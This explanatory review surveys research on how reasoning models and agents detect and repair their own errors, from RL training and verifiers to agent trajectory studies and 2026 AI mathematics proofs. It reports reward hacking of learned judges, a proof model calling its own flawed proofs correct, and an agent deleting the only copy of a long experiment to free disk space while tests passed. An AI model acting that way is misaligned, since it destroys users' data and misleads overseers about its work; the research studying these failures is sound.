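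OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers published every training stage. The word "wait" became about 100 times as common in its output after a stage whose data included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the frequency from about 5 to 12 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. So reinforcement learning can make the word more common, but it rarely introduces it.

This leaves open where self-correction comes from, because a model can revise its work without writing "wait" or write the word without revising anything. Kou and colleagues therefore also gave models pairs of partial solutions that were identical except that one contained an inserted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" or a similar word followed. Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at distinguishing solutions with an error from those without, but also more likely to write such words in general, which can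 produce more false alarms. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that R1-Zero's answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

DeepSeek-R1's training used outcome supervision, which rewards a model for its final answer, while process supervision scores each reasoning step. Outcome supervision takes fewer resources and lets the model find its own methods, but it also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

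Models can often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In the logic puzzles that Tyen and colleagues collected, 45 of 300 solutions had the right answer, but only 6 solutions were free of errors. At least 39 of the 45 right answers therefore came from faulty reasoning, and outcome supervision would have rewarded them all.

Lightman and colleagues trained one model to judge solutions using 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and another using only final answers. Each model then chose the solution it rated highest from many attempts at the same problem. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for about 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the other.

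DeepSeek avoided using trained models to judge R1's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such judges are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. A program that compares a model's numerical answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit.

Chen and colleagues found that researchers were moving towards step-by-step signals in both training and evaluation for long jobs, where a single final result is least informative. They warn that if training and evaluation rely on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, the evaluation may not reveal flaws in the training.

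Mathematical proofs have no final number to compare, so DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses trained checkers. Human experts first graded proofs written by models, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists a proof's problems and predicts its grade.

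If the reward depended only on the grade, the verifier could correctly give a bad proof a 0 but make up the reasons. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the problems the verifier lists are real and whether they justify the grade. The verifier's reward also depends on this judgment.

The verifier's grades then serve as rewards for a model that writes proofs. This model also assesses its own proof, and part of its reward depends on the accuracy of that assessment, so it gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for calling a flawed proof correct. DeepSeek had noticed that when the model was asked to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found problems.

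As the proof writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so DeepSeek runs the verifier many times on each new proof and has the second checker confirm the problems the verifier reports. This gives the verifier new training examples without more human grading. But if both checkers miss the same kind of gap, the proof writer is rewarded for proofs that contain it.

The system does well on competition problems, but most work by agents has no equivalent of a rigorous proof.

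### Recovering from errors in agent tasks

In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured how often agents recover from their own mistakes. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on two benchmarks. BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn tests whether an agent calls the right software functions over several exchanges, and τ²-Bench tests whether it can serve customers while following a company's rules. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the trajectories, marked clear errors and judged whether the agent had later fixed them.

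About 84% of the trajectories contained an error. The agent recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps, a figure that covers both detecting and repairing the error. It fixed every error in 14% of the trajectories that contained any, but in only 3% of those on τ²-Bench.

ReflectPO trains an agent on recoveries from its own failed runs. The system has the agent attempt the same task several times and looks for points where the attempts diverge and lead to different results. A stronger model compares a worse attempt with a better one and writes a hint about what to reconsider. The system then restores the environment to a point after the mistake, adds the hint and lets the agent continue. It also creates hints for runs in which the agent keeps repeating itself without making progress.

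The training step removes the hint from the agent's context, so the agent learns to recover without it. New actions receive a reward if the recovered run ends better than the original.

The method also assigns credit to single steps without human labels. Suppose eight attempts begin identically, and then four look up a customer's account while four guess its details. If three of the lookup attempts and one of the guessing attempts succeed, the average success rate is 50%. The lookup attempts succeeded 75% of the time, so looking up the account gets a credit of 0.25, while guessing, with a 25% success rate, gets −0.25.

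ReflectPO raised the model's average benchmark score from 39.6% to 45.4%, while Reinforce++, a standard reinforcement learning method, raised it to 41.3%. Both methods reduced errors, but Reinforce++ left the recovery rate largely unchanged. With ReflectPO, the agent recovered from only about 21% of its errors, 2.49 percentage points more than with Reinforce++. Much of the improvement in its score probably came from making fewer errors.

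In one example of the intended self-correction, a user wanted a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent converted the amount to $2,857.14 but set the limit to 20,000. No error message appeared because 20,000 is a valid limit. In its next step, the agent compared the limit with the converted amount, noticed the mistake and corrected the limit.

### The 2023 finding and current models

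Reasoning models can correct many errors while working on a problem. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, so they sometimes corrected errors in their own answers more often than errors in the user's message. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after an inserted error 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. The 2023 conclusion that models cannot correct their reasoning no longer holds for mathematics problems like these.

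A model with a small blind spot can still be poor at correcting errors. On the hardest set of problems, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on R1's reasoning did equally well wherever Tsui placed the error, but it got about half of the answers wrong. On the easiest set, the same model had a blind spot of 49%.

The original finding has held up better for models that review a finished answer without new information. In *MatSciBench*, published in 2025, such reviews still made more answers wrong than they corrected. Telling Qwen3's reasoning models to verify their totals barely improved their results on the running-sum task. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues still counted the unreliability of intrinsic self-correction among the field's most important critical findings.

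Success in mathematics also does not carry over fully to agent tasks. With reasoning on in both cases, Qwen3-14B overcame 84% of Tsui's inserted errors, while the smaller Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its errors in Li and Cai's trajectories. The models and tests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. Tsui put the error immediately before the point where the model continued, whereas an agent may have to find an error many steps back. Unlike inserted errors, an agent's own errors are ones it tends to make, and it may be less likely to recognise them.

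Li and Cai cite a 2026 benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, in which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. Tsui suggests that systems with several agents could partly avoid this problem by passing one agent's work to another, so that it no longer appears as the checker's own. If both agents use the same model, this helps only with errors the model can already recognise, which made up at most about one in nine of the models' real mistakes in Tsui's test.

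## Step-by-step studies of where agent runs go wrong

Most experiments on self-correction insert an error or ask a model to review a short answer. To learn how agents handle their own mistakes in long runs, researchers have collected complete trajectories and labelled each step.

### The first mistake in 2,518 runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs from three areas. In 565 runs, agents resolved reported problems in real software projects. In 1,851, they did varied tasks from Terminal-Bench by typing commands. The researchers call this "computer use", although the agents did not use a graphical interface. In the other 102, agents analysed biological data. The software and terminal runs used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and averaged about 30 steps.

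A step counted as an error if it changed something rather than just reading information, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. The earliest such step was the run's first mistake. Deciding what an agent should have known takes judgement. For example, our migration agent's faulty discount routine might not count if nothing the agent had read showed how PostgreSQL treats a missing row.

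Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was.

About 1,125 runs contained a mistake, and the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of them. A language model read the trajectories and classified 38.5% of the runs with a mistake as ones where the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the first mistake. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. When there was no visible failure, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

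Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A rejected command late in a run therefore often results from an earlier misunderstanding.

In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single step where things went wrong. The study also found that about 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct. This is partly because about half of these "silent" failures had no wrong steps, so they necessarily ended on a correct one.

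Some successful runs also did serious damage. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The task's tests still passed. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them.

### Recovering without noticing

Software agents solved 72% of their tasks after a first mistake, although in 76% of cases their reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed it. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% mainly reflects the terminal runs, which made up about three quarters of the runs with a mistake. With equal numbers of runs from each area, the overall rate would have been about 45%.

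Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback agents receive. Software projects usually come with tests. If an agent's change breaks something, a test fails, and the agent can edit the code until the test passes without recognising that its original idea was wrong. Terminal tasks often have no tests, so an agent may see that something is wrong without learning what it is.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs and identified the point in each after which the agent never recovered. In 24% of the runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after that point.

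Within each area, recovery rates differed by at most two percentage points between agents that noticed their first mistake and those that did not. Zhao and colleagues found that 92% of successful runs responded to an error signal, compared with 37% of failed ones. This does not necessarily contradict the first result, because they counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. In failed runs, that point typically came one step after the decisive error, so those agents had much less time to respond.

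The feedback explanation is plausible, but Rahman and colleagues did not check it by giving agents the same task with and without tests, and software and terminal tasks differ in other ways too. Some software runs also used OpenHands, a scaffold that does not record the agent's reasoning separately, so software agents may have seemed less aware of their mistakes than they were.

### Whether errors cause more errors

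In software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. An error was therefore 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as errors spreading through a run.

Hard tasks alone could produce similar figures. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong on 95 tasks and 60% wrong on five others of the same length, and no step affects the next. Most wrong steps then come from the five hard tasks, so the step after a wrong one is wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 3.2% after a correct one. An error is about 12 times as likely after a wrong step, even though no error caused another. With 30 steps per task, about half of these hypothetical runs would contain no error, as in the real software runs.

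The labels may also exaggerate the effect. Some came from the dataset that Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built for *CodeTracer*. Their annotators traced each fault back from a failed test through a chain of linked steps, which tends to mark groups of related steps as wrong.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that labels on finished runs can never separate what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They propose restoring a run to an exact point, changing only the history that the agent sees, and letting it continue. Restoring a run is difficult, however. In a test with randomly failing tools, restored copies agreed with each other at all 24 points but differed from the original run at up to 20 of them, because the saved copies had left out the position of the random-number generator.

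Experiments show that mistakes can cause later failures, as in self-conditioning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite another example, ChainSWE, in which agents fix several bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one with a correct copy of the project, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested the effect of changing a single action. They collected 62 runs in which small models had reliably failed at simulated office work for an online shop. Another model read each failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent continued from there. To allow for luck, they also let the agent continue from the same point with its original action, and subtracted that success rate. The best model's replacements raised success by 51.3 percentage points. One different action was therefore often enough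 to save a run, but the replaced action did not necessarily cause the failure, because the new action might have revealed a fact that the agent had overlooked much earlier.

Task difficulty also affects how often an error spreads. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted errors into models' written reasoning. The errors carried through in 5% to 8% of cases on grade-school mathematics, about 22% on the MMLU exam questions, and 32% to 44% on a harder set of reasoning tasks. The 11- to 14-fold difference in agent runs probably reflects both hard tasks and errors that caused further errors, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

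### Locating mistakes in finished runs

Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a run. Of the six leading models they tried, the best found the exact step in 26.8% of the flawed software runs and 32.3% of the flawed terminal runs. On the much shorter science runs, the best score was 63.2%.

The models were often close, and counting answers within three steps of the correct one as right raised the best score on software runs to 48.7%. Long runs seem to be a general problem, since *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that models' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of its runs.

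Models scored better when they only had to decide whether a run contained a mistake, but some of those scores are misleading. GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the flawed terminal runs, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 80% of the correct ones. Three quarters of the runs were flawed, so a program that flagged every run would have scored almost as well on F1, the study's combined measure of precision and recall. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged too few software runs, missing about two thirds of the flawed ones.

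The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, to do this job. Scout has 4 billion parameters. It first learned from written explanations of why each step in a trajectory was right or wrong, which a larger model had produced with the human labels in front of it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Scout mainly for

(share of correct steps it labels correct) × (share of wrong steps it labels wrong)

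Most steps are correct, so a model could score well on many measures by approving every step. The reward multiplies the two shares, so approving every step of a flawed run earns zero, whereas averaging them would give 0.5.

On runs held back from training, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. It also helped agents by choosing the best of several attempts at the same task:

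| Benchmark | Single attempt | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (science) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The improvement on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight of its 89 tasks. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, which may explain why it helped most there. BixBench is a better test of whether the skill carries over, because Scout's training included no science runs. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose almost as well as Scout, with 77.4%.

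The results show that a specialised verifier can recognise better runs. However, it can choose a successful run only if the agent has already produced one, and choosing among runs does not require the agent to correct anything.

### Checking a complete solution

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well agents check their own work. They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In each run, language models identified the first point where the agent had a complete solution, whether right or wrong. The researchers then repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it.

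| Measure, averaged over ten models | Result |
|---|---|
| First complete solutions that were right | 31.9% |
| Complete solutions that agents checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions whose first check exposed an error | 61.4% |
| Exposed errors that agents repaired by the end | 49.4% |
| Solutions that passed the first check and were right | 51.5% |
| Final solutions that were right | 57.3% |

The agents therefore almost always checked their work, and solutions that failed the check were wrong 93% of the time. But passing the check was weak evidence that a solution was right. Out of 100 first solutions, about 32 were right, and 29 of those passed the agent's check. About 26 of the 68 wrong ones also passed, so only slightly more than half of the solutions that passed were right. This share was higher for stronger models, reaching 67% for Opus 4.8, partly because more of their first solutions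 were right.

Luo and colleagues counted an error as detected if the check's output showed it, even if the agent overlooked it. Failing to notice an error therefore lowers their "repair" rate, as does failing to fix it. They counted only the first round of checks. In that round, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exposed errors in 49% of its wrong solutions, but its accuracy rose by 36.5 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end. Errors exposed in the first round and later repaired account for only about 20 of those points. Much of the rest must have come from later checks or other revisions, so the first-round figure understates how many errors the agent eventually corrected.

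Detection rates were lower for the stronger models. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest, exposed 70% of its wrong solutions, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's errors may have been harder to find, since it avoided many of the errors that the weaker model made, so its lower rate does not necessarily mean that it is worse at checking.

### Repair and final accuracy

Across the ten models, the repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of how important recovery is. But part of the relationship is built into the measures, since a repaired solution counts as a success in both. In general,

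final accuracy = first-solution accuracy + share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

Each successful repair turns a wrong result into a right one, so a higher repair rate raises final accuracy unless something else offsets it.

General ability probably explains much of the rest. In the study's figures for each model, the accuracy of the first solution, which agents produce before any checking, also correlates at 0.98 with final accuracy. Models that are good at solving tasks are also good at repairing solutions. With only ten models, the data can't show whether improving repair alone would raise final accuracy as much as the correlation between the two suggests.

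Luo and colleagues came closer to testing this by training models to check and repair their own work. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). The teacher usually demonstrates the whole task, so the student is trained on checks of the teacher's solutions, which may contain different mistakes from its own.

In the new method, the student works until it has a complete solution, then the teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over to check and repair it. The researchers keep only successful runs and train the student only on the teacher's part. They give the teacher detailed instructions on how to check, but remove these from the training examples so that the student learns to check without them.

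| Student | Before training | Trained on the teacher's whole runs | Trained on the teacher's checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The new method also did less damage to other skills. On SWE-bench Verified, training on the teacher's whole runs lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 62.0% to 36.1%, while training on checks and repairs lowered it only to 59.8%.

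On average, the accuracy of the students' first solutions rose by 5.5 percentage points, and the net gain from later changes rose by 7.2 points. The training improved first solutions even though its examples began only after a solution was complete.

### When to leave an agent alone

If an agent often recovers from errors unaided, outside help may interrupt a repair it was about to make. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%. The rate was 55% on a benchmark of mostly desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, though the two sets of runs also used different models.

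The median recovery took two steps on the desktop benchmark and three on web tasks, though a few took dozens. In 172 cases, the agent recovered without any visible sign that it had recognised the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages, then choose the right product and carry on.

Agents often failed a task even after recovering from some of their errors. They completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none.

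Duan and colleagues found that after recovering from one error, an agent recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 48% of errors of other types. They suggest that agents learn from their recoveries, but some types of error may be easy to repair every time. Separating these explanations would require comparing recovery rates for the same type of error with and without an earlier recovery.

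They also built ReCoF, a system that predicts whether an agent will recover from an error. It uses the task and up to five recent steps, ending at the error, and combines patterns from past runs with a language model's judgement. On the desktop benchmark, ReCoF identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that agents failed to recover from, depending on the model running the agent. They suggest letting an agent continue if it is likely to recover and helping it otherwise. But they gave ReCoF the location of each error, which a real monitoring system would have to find, and they did not test whether helping the agent would have improved the outcome.

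Errors in agent runs are hard to find in time. In the failed Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came at step 7 of 27 and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16, when the run was often already beyond recovery. A monitoring model that read the runs as they unfolded flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point.

Canale and Soulis tested having a model supervise an agent during a run. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action, with one replacement allowed per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failed runs afterwards but the weakest of five as a live supervisor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much smaller model, was one of the two best supervisors. Explaining a known failure is easier than supervising a live run in one important respect, because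 the model does not have to decide whether anything is wrong.

These results support timing checks according to the action. Waiting two or three steps after an agent types into the wrong field does little harm and often lets it recover. But if our migration agent is about to send a customer an invoice without a total, the check has to come before the invoice goes out.

### What counts as an error or a recovery

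The recovery rates in these studies differ partly because they measure different things:

| Study | Error | Recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | First step that leads the task away from a solution | The agent solves the whole task | 30.5% of runs with such a step |
| Luo and colleagues | Complete solution that fails the official tests | The final solution passes, after a first check exposed the error | 49.4% of exposed errors |
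| Duan and colleagues | Any event that puts the task in a wrong state | That particular problem is gone | 52% of errors |

ReflectPO's 18.7% differs from the other figures because it is a share of individual wrong steps. Luo and colleagues' figure also excludes wrong solutions that passed the first check. Multiplying their average detection and repair rates gives an overall repair rate of about 30% for wrong solutions, which happens to match Rahman and colleagues' figure for a different measure.

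How a study defines an error affects how many it finds, even on the same benchmark. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful Terminal-Bench runs had recovered from at least one error, while Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in 23% of theirs. The two collections have five models in common, so different models are unlikely to explain most of the gap. For agents that research questions online, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives a figure of 36.9%. A strict definition such as the one Rahman and colleagues used leaves out many small slips. Because these tend to be the easiest errors to repair, excluding them probably makes agents look worse at recovering.

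## What results in mathematics show

Errors in mathematics are harder to dispute, because a proof fails if any step it depends on is false. In 2026, AI models proved some of the best-known conjectures in the subject, sometimes with arguments hundreds of pages long. These proofs are some of the strongest evidence that AI can complete a long piece of reasoning. They are weaker evidence that an agent can check its own work, because a program or a person may have caught the errors.

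### Four kinds of result

Different kinds of mathematics tasks test different abilities. A model may have to give a final answer that matches a key, write a proof for people to grade, write a proof in the language Lean for a computer to check, or solve a problem that nobody has solved before.

| Kind of result | Abilities it tests | What can detect errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer that matches a key | Planning and execution, plus detection and repair of errors that would change the answer | The model, until it answers |
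| Written proof that people grade | Planning and execution, plus detection and repair of any error or gap | The model while it works, then the graders |
| Proof that Lean checks | Planning, execution and repair | Lean, and the model if it first works without Lean |
| Solution to an open problem | All of these, and progress tracking if the run is long | People, Lean or a special program, depending on the problem |

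A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning. For example, it might count the first few cases, guess the pattern and extend it without proof. But a model working without tools gets no outside help before it answers, so it must have found on its own any errors it corrected.

The benchmark FrontierMath uses this format for much harder problems. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind system scored 48% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. Machine Herald (2026) described this as the highest score recorded. Some of the system's agents review the proofs that others write, but Machine Herald noted that DeepMind had not reported in detail how often flawed proofs got past these reviewers. Stronger models have come out since, and the open problems they have solved are better evidence of what AI can do.

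Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also includes open problems whose solutions a program can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, where any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Nobody had found one when Epoch AI set the problem, but a computer can test a proposed grid in moments. By August 2026, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems in the set, according to Understanding AI.

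### Proofs that people grade

Models that were good at finding final answers were once very bad at writing proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and expert judges graded each proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. The models often assumed that a pattern from a few small cases always held, or skipped a crucial step by calling it obvious. When models graded the proofs, they gave far more points than the human judges did.

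Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The mathematician Daniel Litt later told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had reached gold on the most recent olympiad.

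Nobody pointed out mistakes before the proofs went to the graders, so each system either made no serious errors in those five proofs or dealt with them itself. This is good evidence of self-verification, but it does not show that the models repaired faulty proofs, because a system can also write several proofs and submit the best. Companies have since trained models specifically to find flaws in their own proofs, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeekMath-V2.

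Olympiad problems have short solutions that their authors already know. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, set ten problems from the research of leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* explains that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, according to Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), although the experts disagreed about one of the six solutions.

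Aletheia uses a generator to propose steps, a verifier to look for flaws and a reviser to fix them (InfoQ, 2026). This lets it detect and repair errors without Lean, but it is far from reliable. The Decoder reported that Aletheia failed on most of the 700 open problems DeepMind tried it on.

OpenAI also initially reported six solutions to First Proof, then reduced the number to five because one proof had a logical flaw. Its staff had selected the best of several attempts, so neither the model nor the staff had detected the flaw.

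### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its user states a theorem exactly, then writes a proof in which every inference follows fixed rules. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each inference and rejects the proof if any fails. Ordinary proofs leave out steps that an expert can fill in, so the Lean version is usually much longer.

Lean is close to an ideal verifier for an agent. It reports where a proof fails, and the agent can try to repair that part. Imperfect tests limit how much an agent can gain from repeated attempts because they accept some wrong answers, and Lean avoids this limit. But if an agent uses Lean throughout its work, the finished proof is better evidence that it can repair errors than that it can find them.

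Lean cannot check whether the stated theorem is the one mathematicians intended. For example, its natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. Lean also lets a user add axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof. A person therefore has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms.

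Checking a theorem's statement in Lean takes far less work than reading its proof. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in a four-page note. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the Lean version, published the same day, has 17 million lines. Nobody could read all of that. An earlier OpenAI result about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero has a 199-page proof, but its Lean statement is only nine lines long. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that this statement uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery.

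Lean matters more because people find many of these proofs very hard to follow. OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than known methods give. Lean has checked a complete version of the proof, but Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that another AI-written paper buried its key idea deep in the text, and that the Lean proof did not help him understand it.

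### The results of 2026

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Around the same time, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine more of Erdős's problems and wrote the proofs in Lean, according to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

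In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. On October 6, the company released results on 372 open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture. Later that month, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

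In December, Google DeepMind's team of agents, Cogentic, proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistics about objects called class groups. In some number systems beyond the whole numbers, a number can have more than one factorisation into primes, and class groups measure how badly unique factorisation fails. Cogentic proved that one of these statistics, which concerns the prime 5, averages exactly 2 across a large family of number systems. Mathematicians had proved the same for the prime 3 in 1971, but for 5 they had been unable to show even that the average was finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

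According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI models, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before early December.

Counterexamples can be short and easy to check, so an agent could find one by making many guesses and keeping one that works. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, and most of the others needed a general argument.

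### How the systems found the proofs

About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal verification, according to *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026). If all of them worked the whole time, they put in about a hundred years of agent time. But no single agent worked for more than four days, so this is evidence more about a very large system than about how long one agent can keep working. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026).

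The October results are more informative about single agents. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The agent had to find its own approach and break the problem into parts, whereas in the million-move Towers of Hanoi experiment researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves. The October results are therefore strong evidence of planning.

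People contributed more to some other results. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) explains that Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and DeepMind, guided the agents that worked on the conjecture. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* describes another multi-agent system whose results all came from work with human experts. By contrast, Faisal's *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026) reports that Cogentic wrote six papers in November with no human involvement after the initial prompt. A person who suggests which approach to drop does some of the error detection, so guided results are weaker evidence that an agent can work alone.

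Companies have disclosed much less about failures. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

For the October release, OpenAI did say how many problems it had given the model. The total was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and OpenAI published 372 results, covering about 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, 63% of these results were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems it tried, and another 27% covered only special cases. The success rate also depends heavily on which problems a company picks, and Leech and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI announcement with a rate of 45%.

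The share of problems solved can also differ greatly from the share of runs that succeed. If the model had ten independent tries at each of 4,000 equally hard problems and succeeded on 1% of tries, it would solve more than 9% of the problems.

It would be even more useful to know how the failed attempts ended. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14. If the model tried each problem once and the other 355 results are right, about 3,645 attempts went wrong in some way. Only 17 of those were released as papers, so something stopped more than 99% of the failures from being presented as proofs.

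If the model itself recognised that those attempts had failed, it is extremely good at judging its own work. But it may have written thousands of wrong proofs with confidence, which other agents, Lean or OpenAI's staff then rejected. In that case, the numbers are weak evidence about its judgement, and an agent without those checks would have reported success on all of them. Lean cannot have done all the filtering, because only 42% of the published results had a complete Lean certificate.

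OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results. A summary of a successful run may leave out wrong turns and cannot show how unsuccessful runs ended. Complete trajectories from a random sample of the 4,000 problems would show how often the agent noticed that its argument did not work and how often it submitted a wrong proof.

### Proofs that were right before Lean checked them

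Many of these proofs were already correct when Lean checked them, so Lean cannot have been the only source of error correction. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model first found the arguments for the August results, people then used it to write them up, and the model put each one into Lean after that. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found their proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18 and put it into Lean the next day. Outside mathematicians checked the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which a general-purpose model produced without a scaffold for searching through proof strategies.

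Not all of the August results depended on one special system. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models, Sol and Fable, later proved one of them in their ordinary chat interfaces. Their task was easier in one respect, because people already knew that AI could solve the problem.

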